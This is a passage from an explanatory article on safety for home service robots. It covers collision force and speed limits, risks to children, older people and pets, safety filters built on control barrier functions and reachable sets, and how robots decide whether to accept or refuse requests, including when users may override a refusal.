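If the person's back is against a wall, the chest can't recoil, so the reduced mass equals the robot's full 15 kg. The force limit is then 140 newtons, and the permitted speed falls to 0.23 metres per second. The table applies the same calculation to other parts of the body, using Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's values.

| Body region | Clamping force limit | Stiffness | Effective body mass | Top speed if free to move | Top speed if clamped |
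|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.18 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.67 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

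The speeds for the head are only the formula's results. According to slides from Fraunhofer IFF (2019), impacts to the head and neck were then not allowed at all.

A hand in the air can take a fairly fast knock because it is light and gets pushed away. The same hand flat on a table can take only a tenth of that speed. ISO's method accounts for little of this difference, because it lowers the force limit for a clamped hand but still treats the hand as a loose 0.6 kg object. The resulting speed limit is 0.67 metres per second, five times the speed listed in the table. Zanella and colleagues warn that the ISO method may underestimate the risk of clamping, especially for the neck, arms and hands. They are right, and this matters at a dinner table, where people rest their hands where the robot puts down the plate.

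The result also depends on whether the force limit is right. With Behrens and Pliske's limit of 110 newtons for an impact on the breastbone, the permitted speed for a free chest falls from 0.54 to 0.21 metres per second, which is below TIAGo's speed limit of 0.25.

A driving base hits harder than an arm at the same speed because the robot's whole mass is moving. For a 60 kg robot that drives into a standing person's shin, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.18 metres per second, or 0.07 if the shin is against a chair leg.

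A robot that can't tell which part of the body it might hit has to assume it will hit the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much this slows the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. If the robot can tell that it could hit only the chest and that nothing is behind the person, it may move at 1.5 metres per second on average. If it has to allow for clamping the person's face against something, the limit is 0.10 metres per second, and moving a plate 60 cm from the counter to the table takes six seconds.

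### Lighter, softer and quicker to notice

According to the formula, a robot may move faster if it is lighter or softer. Halving its effective mass from 15 to 7.5 kg raises the permitted speed against a chest that is free to move from 0.54 to 0.70 metres per second. For a free hand, it makes almost no difference, because the hand's small mass largely determines the limit. For a clamped hand, the permitted speed rises by about 40%.

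Designers can make an arm lighter by moving the motors out of it. In a tendon-driven joint, a motor in the shoulder or torso pulls a cable that bends the elbow, much as a muscle in the forearm bends a finger. The mass felt in a collision also depends on how the joints are bent and on the direction of the blow. If the arm has more joints than a task needs, its controller can use a posture that reduces this mass in the direction of the person.

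Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi go further and use the controller to make the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. In their simulations, the arm could then move faster while staying within the ISO limits. The method should help when someone leans on the arm, but I would trust it less in a hard knock, which may be over before the motors can respond.

Padding lowers the combined stiffness of robot and tissue. If the robot's forearm has a foam cover with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre (an illustrative value), the permitted speed for a free face rises from 0.13 to 0.38 metres per second. The foam compresses by 6.5 mm at the force limit, so it has to be thicker than that. Once it is flat, the face is in effect hitting the metal underneath. Padding also spreads the force over a larger area. Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles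 the permitted speed. This works only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit, so on the breastbone the benefit would stop at about 1.2 square centimetres.

Springs in the joints have a similar effect to padding, and Sárosi lists such compliant mechanisms among the recent trends in humanoid safety. Springs make the arm harder to position precisely, which matters in tasks such as pouring tea. A spring under tension also stores energy, and the sudden release of that energy can whip the arm forward.

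Many robots detect collisions by monitoring the current in their motors. The software calculates the torque each joint should need for the movement it is making and compares this with the torque estimated from the motor current. If the difference is too large, something is probably pushing on the arm, and the robot stops or backs off. The threshold is a compromise, because friction or a saucepan that is fuller than expected also causes a difference, and a very sensitive robot keeps stopping when there has been no collision.

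Contact detection usually comes too late to reduce the first blow. In the two-mass model with a 15 kg robot, the force peaks about 33 milliseconds after contact with a free chest, 11 milliseconds after contact with a face and 4 milliseconds after contact with a hand. Even the fast industrial arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds needs another 100 to stop. The foam cover would delay the peak on the face to about 31 milliseconds, which helps a little. Detection is much more useful after the first blow, when it can stop the robot from pressing on a trapped hand.

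Engineers can also limit the energy the controller puts into a movement. In a virtual energy tank, the software starts with a fixed amount of energy and subtracts whatever the motors add. When the tank is empty, the motors can't add any more. Zanella and colleagues point out that a tank that starts with a lot of energy provides hardly any protection, and that a robot can stay within its energy limit and still release the energy dangerously fast.

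### Children

The limits come from tests on healthy adult volunteers, nearly all of working age. ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover home robots, and ISO (2025) also excludes aids for people with physical impairments from its scope, so a home-robot designer who uses these limits is applying them to people they weren't meant to cover.

The formula can be misleading when the person is small. If a 15 kg child replaces the 40 kg adult chest and the other values stay the same, the permitted speed rises from 0.54 to 0.65 metres per second. The speed rises because a lighter body moves away more easily, which reduces the force on the chest, but the child may then fall over.

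Crash tests suggest that when a robot hits a person, the fall is often more dangerous than the impact. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) reports collisions between a mobility robot and dummies of a child aged three to five and an adult man. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. At 3.1 metres per second, a chest impact gave the child a 32% chance of serious injury without the passenger and 51% with it. At 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, the tests showed no significant risk of serious injury from the impact itself. However, in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, hitting the ground afterwards would have caused a serious head injury, and lowering the robot's speed did not reliably prevent this. The floor was concrete, so falls onto carpet would presumably cause less severe injuries.

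The researchers also built a computer model of head impacts, which predicts that a robot could give a child under 18 kg a concussion at just 0.15 metres per second. This is hard to reconcile with the crash tests, where the standard measure of head injury was very low even at 1.0 metre per second. The model's findings on design are easier to believe. The robot's mass hardly affected the risk above 20 kg, but the risk dropped considerably below 10 kg. Covering the robot in rubber instead of hard plastic reduced the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82%.

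### Older people and people who cannot move away

Pain is a poor guide to injury in old age. If older people simply felt pain sooner, engineers could lower the limits to match, but the measurements disagree:

- *Age-Related Changes in Pain Perception Are Associated With Altered Functional Connectivity* found that older participants tolerated more pressure on the finger, wrist and shoulder before it hurt.
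- Martini, Ortis and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception*, found that the older group felt pain sooner at the heel, later at the base of the spine and at about the same pressure on the breastbone. This "older" group had an average age of only 55.
- *Pain thresholds in elderly individuals*, which covered 230 people aged 60 to 96, found lower thresholds in women than in men, and in people with chronic pain than in those without.
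- *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* found lower thresholds in people under 30 than in those over 30, but the older group was mostly in its thirties and forties.

A higher pain threshold would not mean that a robot can safely press harder on an older person, because skin and bone can weaken while the threshold stays the same or rises. The person might then be injured before feeling any pain.

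Paez-Granados and Billard estimate that people over 70 have 1.7 to 1.9 times the usual risk of a fracture. In their tests with an adult dummy, being hit by a 133 kg robot moving at 1.0 metre per second corresponded to a 7.7% chance of a broken shin. If the multiplier applies directly, the chance for someone over 70 is about 13 to 15%.

An older person's skin can tear at forces that wouldn't bruise a younger person. *Risk factors for skin tears in the older adults* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies in which between 0.88% and 20.8% of older people had skin tears. The causes include handling by carers and the removal of sticking plasters. People who had torn their skin before were at much higher risk, and in one of the studies the odds were about twice as high for people who couldn't reposition themselves. The ISO limits come from tests that pushed straight into the body,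 but a robot that pulls a sleeve along someone's forearm drags the skin sideways, so it could comply with every limit in the table and still tear the skin.

For people who can't move away, the "clamped" column is a safer choice than the higher limits for transient contact, even if nothing has visibly trapped them. Someone in a wheelchair has a rigid backrest behind them, and someone in bed has a mattress. Some of these people also have reduced sensation, for example after a spinal injury, and wouldn't notice the robot pressing on their foot.

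The clamping limits don't suit lifting a person. Someone who weighs 60 kg presses down with about 590 newtons. If a robot's two arms share this equally between the back and the thighs, each carries 295 newtons, which exceeds the limits of 210 newtons for the back and 220 for the thighs. Human carers exceed those limits every day without causing harm, because they spread the load over a large area. The risk in a lift depends on how long the pressure lasts, where it is concentrated and whether the skin slides. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards have no method for assessing such sustained contact.

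### Dogs, hedgehogs and other animals

All of these limits are for human bodies. A dog can't tell a tester when contact starts to hurt, and a dachshund's ribs, a cat's tail and a rabbit's spine would each need their own limits.

The best controlled evidence on robots touching animals comes from tests of robotic lawnmowers. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 models into dead hedgehogs. Every mower had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young hedgehogs that weighed less than 200 grams. Some models caused extensive damage, while others consistently caused none. Mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive were safer. In a follow-up, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs and Designing a Safety Test* (2024), Rasmussen and colleagues worked on a standard test with hedgehog dummies, so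 that manufacturers would not need carcasses.

We can learn little about a kitchen robot from the injuries, because a mower has spinning blades and TIAGo doesn't. A dead hedgehog also can't run away, although a live one may well curl up and stay put. The detection results are more relevant. A bumper responds only if the object pushes back hard enough, and a 200-gram animal weighs 2 newtons, so a robot can push it along or ride over it without triggering the sensor. A 5 kg dog on a smooth floor would resist with perhaps 15 to 25 newtons before it slid. A collision detector tuned to the human limit of 130 newtons for a lower leg would miss that, at least until the dog was pinned against a cupboard.

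The large differences between mowers are encouraging because they show that design can prevent much of the harm. A comparable indoor test would need dummies of a paw, a tail and a sleeping cat, and would have to cover the robot's wheels, its arm and the fridge door.

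## How can a robot keep working while people move around it?

A robot that halts whenever something moves nearby may never finish a task in a busy kitchen. A rule against hitting people doesn't prevent this, because a robot that never moves satisfies it. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car joining a busy motorway. Waiting until no other car is close would be safest, but it isn't reasonable in heavy traffic. Engineers therefore also require the robot to finish its task eventually.

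### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, which can occur when a robot plans a path through a crowd. The robot predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds and treats those places as blocked. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the blocked areas become, because people may turn or speed up. In a dense crowd, the areas soon merge and cover every path, so the robot stands still.

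*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot could freeze even if it predicted everyone's path perfectly. When people stream through a doorway, a robot that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap, even though they would make room if it moved forward. The planner therefore needs to model how people and the robot give way to each other.

A flat is rarely crowded, but one person can block a hallway. Most people would step aside for a robot carrying a tray. Someone with a walking frame might not be able to, and a dog may not move, so a robot that relies on others to make way will get stuck more often around the people who need it most.

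A planner can also keep the robot away from places where it is likely to get stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths, identifies the zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and turns the robot away from it early. In challenging scenarios, this reduced freezing by more than 80% and raised success rates by up to 50%. The method makes the robot less likely to need an abrupt stop, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will stop when it has to.

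A robot can keep working while people move around it by using a safety filter, which is software between the planner and the motors that changes or replaces any command that could lead to an unsafe state. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that the filter acts before the robot moves and works regardless of how the planner was trained. Some filters adjust the command slightly, and others switch to a backup manoeuvre.

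### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, *h*, is a number that software calculates from the positions of the robot and everything around it. It is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when the situation is unsafe. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant called the gain. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. Close to it, *h* may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If *h* starts at a positive value *h*₀ and the robot always satisfies the condition, *h* stays at or above *h*₀e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero.

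Suppose a robot and a person face each other in a hallway with a gap *d* between them, and the robot must keep at least 0.5 metres away. Then *h* = *d* − 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed *v* and the person at speed *w*, the gap shrinks at *v* + *w*, so the condition becomes

*v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.5) − *w*

With a gap of 1.2 metres and a gain of 1 per second, the robot may approach a still person at up to 0.7 metres per second. If the person approaches at 0.5 metres per second, the limit falls to 0.2. If they approach at 1 metre per second, the limit is −0.3, so the robot must back away at at least 0.3 metres per second. The table shows the limits given by the same formula for other gaps and for the running dog.

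| Gap | Nobody moving | Person approaching at 0.5 m/s | Person approaching at 1 m/s | Dog running at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s | −0.5 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m/s | 0.2 m/s | −0.3 m/s | −1.3 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | −0.4 m/s | −0.9 m/s | −1.9 m/s |

In a hallway the filter only has to lower the speed. In open space it solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If the planner asks for velocity *u*₀, the filter sends the motors the velocity *u* that

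minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

so it picks the safe command nearest to the one the planner wanted. Each obstacle adds one condition of the same form. Computers solve such problems in a few milliseconds or less.

This helps prevent freezing because only movement towards the person reduces the gap. Say the robot is 60 cm from someone at the sink and wants to pass them at 0.5 metres per second, at an angle of 60 degrees to the line between them. It would be moving towards the person at 0.25 metres per second and sideways at 0.43. The filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.1 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot curves past at about 0.44 metres per second. But if the person is standing in the doorway the robot is heading for, the filter stops the robot, and the planner has to find another way round.

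The gain α determines how late the robot brakes. When the robot approaches a still person as fast as the filter allows, it has to decelerate at α times its speed. At 0.5 metres per second, a gain of 1 makes it start braking when the gap is 1 metre and requires a deceleration of 0.5 m/s². A gain of 10 lets it keep its full speed until the gap is 55 cm, but requires 5 m/s², which is too abrupt for a tall robot carrying soup.

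### Reachable sets and stored braking manoeuvres

The barrier condition uses the person's current speed, which can change quickly. Suppose someone is standing still 1.2 metres away and the robot approaches at the permitted 0.7 metres per second. The person suddenly walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s², as in the earlier examples, it is still moving at about 0.35 metres per second when they collide.

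A reachable-set filter avoids this by allowing for anything the person could do next. The reachable set contains all positions that a person or robot could occupy within a given time, under stated limits on speed and acceleration. For a hand that can move at up to 2 metres per second, the set after a tenth of a second is a ball of radius 20 cm around the hand's measured position, plus an allowance for sensor error.

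Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put such a filter around a neural network that steers a robot arm. The network picks a new target five times a second. The filter runs 250 times a second and does the following each time:

1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of the planned movement and adds a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path.
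2. It calculates the space that each part of the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy until the arm is at rest.
3. If these spaces never overlap, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of movement, and the filter stores the braking manoeuvre.
4. If they overlap, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last successful check.

The arm starts at rest and always has a checked way to stop, so as long as the assumptions hold, it will have stopped before anyone can touch it. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this reasoning to other robotic environments.

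Thumm and Althoff tested the filter in simulation. The simulated person replayed a motion-capture recording of somebody walking to a table and using a wrench, with random changes to the position and start time. When the arm's targets were random, about 20% of episodes ended in a dangerous collision without the filter, and none did with it. The arm reached its target in about 65% of episodes either way. With the filter, the person walked into the arm after it had stopped in another 10% of episodes, and the arm ran out of time in the remaining 25%, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

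In a second experiment, the shortest path always led through the person. Without the filter, the network still caused dangerous collisions in about a quarter of episodes late in training. A collision ended the episode, so the network rarely got far enough to find a detour and never learned to reach the target. With the filter, it learned to go around the person. The person's movements were recorded and couldn't change in response to the robot, so the experiment is a decent test of avoidance but a poor model of how a person and a robot would move around each other in a kitchen.

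### Slowing down enough for a gentle touch

A robot that must stop before any contact still loses a lot of time when it shares a table with someone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* presents a later version of the filter, SARA shield, which lets the arm keep moving if any possible contact would be gentle enough. It checks this by comparing the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for each part of the person's body.

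The limit on the arm's kinetic energy can be much higher if the arm can't clamp the person. For a sharp edge against a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it is clamped. In one test, the researchers calculated an effective mass of 4.3 kg for their arm, which makes the corresponding speeds about 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. For example, the filter rules out clamping against a table if the hand can't reach the table in time, if the space between arm and table is wider than the hand, or if the arm is moving away from the table.

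To measure how much work the robot could do, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. The real arm stood still during the recordings. The researchers then simulated the arm moving between two points on the same table under different safety rules, and calculated how much of its path it completed compared with an arm with no safeguard.

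| Safety rule | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop before the person's reachable set meets the arm | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, with the check for clamping | 92.6% |

The fixed zone did so badly because people working at the table were nearly always inside it. On a real arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path, compared with 55.9% for the filter that stops before contact. The researchers also ran the arm into a force-measuring device, using four tool shapes and the settings for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

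These are the best results in this section for close-quarters work, but they depend on conditions that a flat doesn't meet. A motion-tracking system measured where people were. The filter needs a map of every surface that could trap somebody, and moving a chair would make that map outdated. The filter also assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, whereas Thumm and Althoff allowed for 2 metres per second in 2022. Finally, it assumes that the person won't actively move into a painful contact, which would be false if someone tripped and fell onto the gripper.

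The method would also help a home robot much less if the robot took longer to stop than these arms do, because a person could move farther in that time.

### Worst cases and predictions

A person washing up at the sink could turn and walk towards the robot, but usually doesn't. The worst-case set contains everywhere the person could reach. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, it has a radius of 1.6 metres after one second, which covers most of a small kitchen. A neural network trained on recordings of people might predict that the person will stay within 20 cm of the sink. The robot could then use the rest of the room, provided the prediction is right.

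Engineers can attach a statistical guarantee to such predictions with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose they record 99 trips from the fridge to the table and measure the largest gap between the person's predicted and actual position on each trip. They use the 95th smallest of these gaps as the radius of a circle around every future predicted position. On a new trip of the same kind, the person has at least a 95% chance of staying inside the circles the whole way.

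The guarantee doesn't limit how far outside the circle the person may be on the other 5% of trips. A robot that makes ten trips a day could have one such trip every other day, although most would not end in a collision. The 95% is also an average over all trips. The circle might contain the person 99% of the time while they sit but 60% of the time when they stand up suddenly, which is when the prediction matters most.

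The hardest condition to meet is that people keep moving as they did in the recordings. A visitor moves differently, and so does the same person with a sore hip. The robot's presence also changes behavior. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people become less cautious around machines as they get used to them, for example by leaving less space around obstacles. Recordings from the first week may therefore be a poor guide to the sixth month. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) shows how tempting optimistic settings can be. In simulated driving, the researchers tuned their filter to the simulated humans so that the robot car could reach its goal. They said that safety in practice would need more conservative settings and data from real drivers.

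A sensible design has the planner use predictions and the filter use worst-case limits. If a person predicted to stay at the sink leaves it, the robot loses some time but still stops. The robot will sometimes freeze unnecessarily because the filter blocks a safe path, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff near someone who bruises easily.

### Filters around vision-language-action models

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. These robots can do a wide range of chores, but they often knock things over. In 2025 and 2026, several groups added safety filters to these models without retraining them.

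*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a second AI model to identify the obstacle the robot was most likely to hit. A depth camera located the obstacle, and the software fitted one ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper. A barrier function then kept the two ellipsoids apart. To test this, the team built SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes in which obstacles stand near the target or in the robot's way.

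*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its function *h* is the solution of Poisson's equation on a 3D map of the room. It behaves like the height of a stretched sheet pinned down at every obstacle and pushed up everywhere else. Leaving the held object unprotected lowered collision avoidance from 91.2% to 76.7%.

The filter has to keep updating the positions of moving obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, compared a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start with one that updated it at every step. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 76% of episodes with no filter, 71% with the fixed position and 27% with updates.

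*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) applies a safety filter to the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the obstacle by following points on its surface from one camera image to the next. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for a robot that serves food. The filter predicts where the arm and the food will go over the next few actions and releases only the actions before the first one that would bring them too close to something.

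| Filter | Simulated obstacles | Episodes with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Park and colleagues | moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
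| Wang and colleagues | various | 52.6% → 6.1% | 25.3% → 25.6% (only if collision-free) |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the groups used different tests and definitions. For instance, Agarwal and Raghunathan count any episode in which the obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre. Counting only recorded contacts lowers their rate from 53.9% to 13.2%.

Filtering often raised the success rate because an unfiltered robot can ruin its own task. Hu and colleagues saw it knock over obstacles, which then hid the object it was supposed to pick up. But more protection can also lower the success rate. When Wilkinson and colleagues reran Hu's filter under their own rules, it completed 68.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for their own filter, but had about three times as many collisions.

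Wang and colleagues' results show freezing most clearly. Their robot had trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations and still broke a safety constraint in more than half of the episodes, so training alone was not enough. The filter removed most of these violations but added almost no successes, so the share of episodes in which the robot did no harm but also didn't finish the task rose from 22% to 68%.

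Part of the reason is that the filter pushes the robot into positions that weren't in the model's training data. Hu and colleagues observed robots that avoided an obstacle by going unusually high, then behaved erratically and failed to return to the task. Agarwal and Raghunathan note that the model doesn't account for the filter's corrections until it plans its next batch of movements.

Tests on real arms are encouraging but small. Wang's robot moved a carrot past an obstacle without contact in all 20 runs with the filter and in none of the 20 without it. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a contact rate of about one in seven. Agarwal and Raghunathan's arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered runs and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. Wilkinson's arm completed two tasks in a row while a person and a ball kept getting in its way, and *h* stayed positive throughout. Of these tests, this one is the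 most like working in a shared kitchen. The obstacles in the simulations were mostly household objects, and in Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations they moved at 5 cm per second, a fortieth of the trotting dog's speed.

### When the estimated position is wrong

A filter can only keep the robot away from the person's estimated position. In the hallway example, if the software estimates a gap of 1.2 metres and the real gap is 1 metre, it permits 0.7 metres per second when it should permit 0.5. If the error never exceeds 20 cm, engineers can subtract 20 cm from *h*, which restores the guarantee but slows the robot. Similarly, they can account for error in the person's estimated speed by subtracting the largest possible error from the permitted speed.

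Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how errors in an obstacle's estimated position reduce the filter's benefit. With still obstacles, the filter kept 92% of its benefit when the estimate was shifted by 2.5 cm and 73% when it was shifted by 5 cm. When the obstacle itself moved 5 cm after the filter had recorded its position, only 28% of the benefit remained. Detecting the obstacle again didn't solve the problem, because the software rejected correct new positions that were too far from the old one. In 6 of 624 episodes, the filter guarded the wrong object.

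Learning the filter from camera images is similarly difficult. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that learned filters reduced collisions, but that collision rates stayed high on two tasks, grabbing and wiping, when the filter used images.

The robot's own arm also appears in the camera images, and the software has to remove it or the robot will try to avoid it. Wilkinson and colleagues delete every point within a small distance of the arm. They state that this loses no information as long as no obstacle starts inside that margin. In a home, one might. If a person is holding the robot's arm for balance, the software could treat their hand as part of the robot.

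### When no command is safe

The barrier condition can require a robot to move faster than its motors allow. A robot that can reverse at only 0.25 metres per second can't back away from the person in the hallway at 0.3 metres per second, or from the dog at 1.3. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a fast obstacle can require speeds beyond their robot's limits. If an obstacle keeps approaching faster than the robot can reverse, the barrier eventually fails, and the robot can at best be stationary when they collide.

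Some filters do not account for the obstacle's speed. Agarwal and Raghunathan's conditions contain no term for it, which hardly matters when the obstacle moves at 5 cm per second. In the hallway, however, this omission would let the robot approach at 0.7 metres per second when it should be backing away.

Conditions can also contradict each other. Suppose the person approaches at 1 metre per second from 1.2 metres in front, while the dog lies 60 cm behind the robot. The robot must back away from the person at 0.3 metres per second or more, but it may back towards the dog at no more than 0.1 metres per second, so no speed satisfies both conditions.

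The designs handle this differently. Agarwal and Raghunathan's current software carries out the model's unfiltered command and logs the event. That is tolerable in a laboratory with a bottle on the table, but wrong next to a person, because the command might make the robot hit them. Park's filter makes an emergency stop. Wang's filter moves the gripper slightly up and away from the nearest forbidden point when even the next action would come too close to something. That may work for an arm over a table, but it could move the robot's elbow closer to someone behind it.

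Thumm and Althoff's filter checks a braking manoeuvre before a conflict arises, so it doesn't have to find a new safe command during one. A robot caught between a person and a dog would stop and let them walk around it. That is probably the right response for a wheeled robot carrying a bowl of soup. A humanoid in mid-step or a robot carrying a person would need a different stored manoeuvre, and someone would have to show that it is safe from every position in which the robot might use it.

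## How does a robot decide whether to carry out a request?

A safety filter limits how a robot moves. Other software has to accept or refuse each request, such as a request to fetch lunch, and deal with anything that interrupts the task.

### The stages of a request

TIAGo stays still if a request isn't one of its four known commands, and returns to its charger after each task. During a task, small state machines control how it drives from one place to another. Each state machine lists states, such as "driving" and "stopped", and the events that switch the robot between them. The 20 cm rule can interrupt a drive.

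A more complete program would also check whether the task is possible before starting it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that cannot make a sandwich because its battery is empty or there is no food in the house. The robot can check its battery beforehand, but it may have to drive to the fridge and open it to find out that there is no food. It may therefore have to refuse several minutes after accepting the request, and if it doesn't go back and explain, the person will keep waiting.

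Interruptions are harder to handle when the robot is touching someone. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) model a robot that helps a physically impaired person put on a coat. If the dressing is interrupted, the software tries to agree with the person on another attempt, and the robot starts again if they agree. If more than two minutes pass without agreement, the robot goes back to waiting for commands and calls a support worker if the person consents.

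The model sends a signal called "DressingComplete" whenever the dressing ends, even if it failed. Another program that relied on this signal could treat someone with one arm in a sleeve as fully dressed.

### Five conditions for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a request should meet before a robot accepts it. The examples here come from the flat:

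1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do the task. TIAGo has no program for ironing a shirt.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it. It can't carry a plate with a broken gripper.
3. **Priority and timing:** it can do it now. It may already be carrying soup.
4. **Social role:** its relationship to the speaker obliges it to obey. A stranger at the door may have no such claim.
5. **Permissibility:** the task doesn't violate a rule, such as a ban on hurting the dog.

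Their software combines the last two conditions in one formula:

obl(*robot*, φ) ∧ ¬per(*robot*, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(*robot*, φ)

Here φ is what the person wants done. The robot adopts φ as a goal if its role obliges it to and it doesn't have permission to refuse. In the demonstration, it may refuse only if the task might harm someone or the robot itself.

In the demonstration, a person gave commands to Nao, a small humanoid robot, on a table. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. The person then told it to walk forward, towards the edge. The software accepted the goal, but the walking routine first switched on the sonar sensors, which detected no surface ahead. The robot refused and gave this as its reason. When the person repeated the command, the software rejected it without trying to carry it out, because it had stored the missing surface as a fact and inferred that walking was unsafe.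 The person promised to catch the robot, the robot agreed, and at the next command it walked forward.

The explanation was useful because the person learned from it which problem to solve. However, the published rules contain no check that the person is close enough to catch the robot. Relying on a promise is reasonable when only a small robot could get hurt, but if someone in the flat promises to hold the dog, the robot should still wait until its sensors show that the dog is out of the way.

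### Which refusals can the user override?

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a robot should give reasons for every refusal and that people should make the final decision in some cases. They propose the following limits. The examples are again from the flat.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The fridge is empty |
| It endangers the user | Yes | The person wants very hot soup in bed |
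| It endangers the surroundings | No | The dog is in the way |
| It would damage the robot | In an emergency | There is water on the floor |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A person with a drinking problem wants a beer |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency | A carer is about to do the job anyway |

The user may accept a risk to themselves but not to others, such as a neighbour or a pet dog, because the choice isn't theirs to make. Letting users override a robot's refusal to break the law is more questionable, because the victim of a crime is usually someone else. Slavkovik and colleagues would require the user to acknowledge the violation and accept liability, but this doesn't protect the victim.

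The proposal also contains a contradiction. One of its examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" while a car is running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that the owner shouldn't be able to override the dog's refusal, but the danger is to the owner, so the table would allow the override. One way to resolve this is to let people accept only risks they know about. Someone who asks for very hot soup knows it can burn them, but the guide dog's owner can't see the car.

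### Rules with exceptions

The fifth condition, permissibility, requires written rules. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to derive such rules from principles such as privacy and autonomy. It calls them SLEEC rules because the principles can be social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural.

Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers first agree on the principles that matter for the robot's job. They then link each principle to something the robot can sense or do. For example, because a robot can't measure autonomy, they might link it to spoken consent, which the robot can recognise. The group writes a simple rule, looks for ways it could cause harm, and adds exceptions until nobody raises a concern that warrants another change.

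One rule is for a robot that helps people dress and can also open the curtains. The first version of the rule has the robot open them whenever the user asks, which respects the user's autonomy. The neighbours might see the user naked, so an exception tells the robot to keep the curtains closed and explain why if the user is undressed. This refusal could badly upset the user, so a second exception tells the robot to open the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed.

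The word "unless" can be ambiguous when a rule has several exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) therefore replaces it with explicit if-then-else steps. For the curtains, these would be:

1. If the person is undressed and highly distressed, open the curtains.
2. Otherwise, if the person is undressed, keep them closed and explain.
3. Otherwise, open them.

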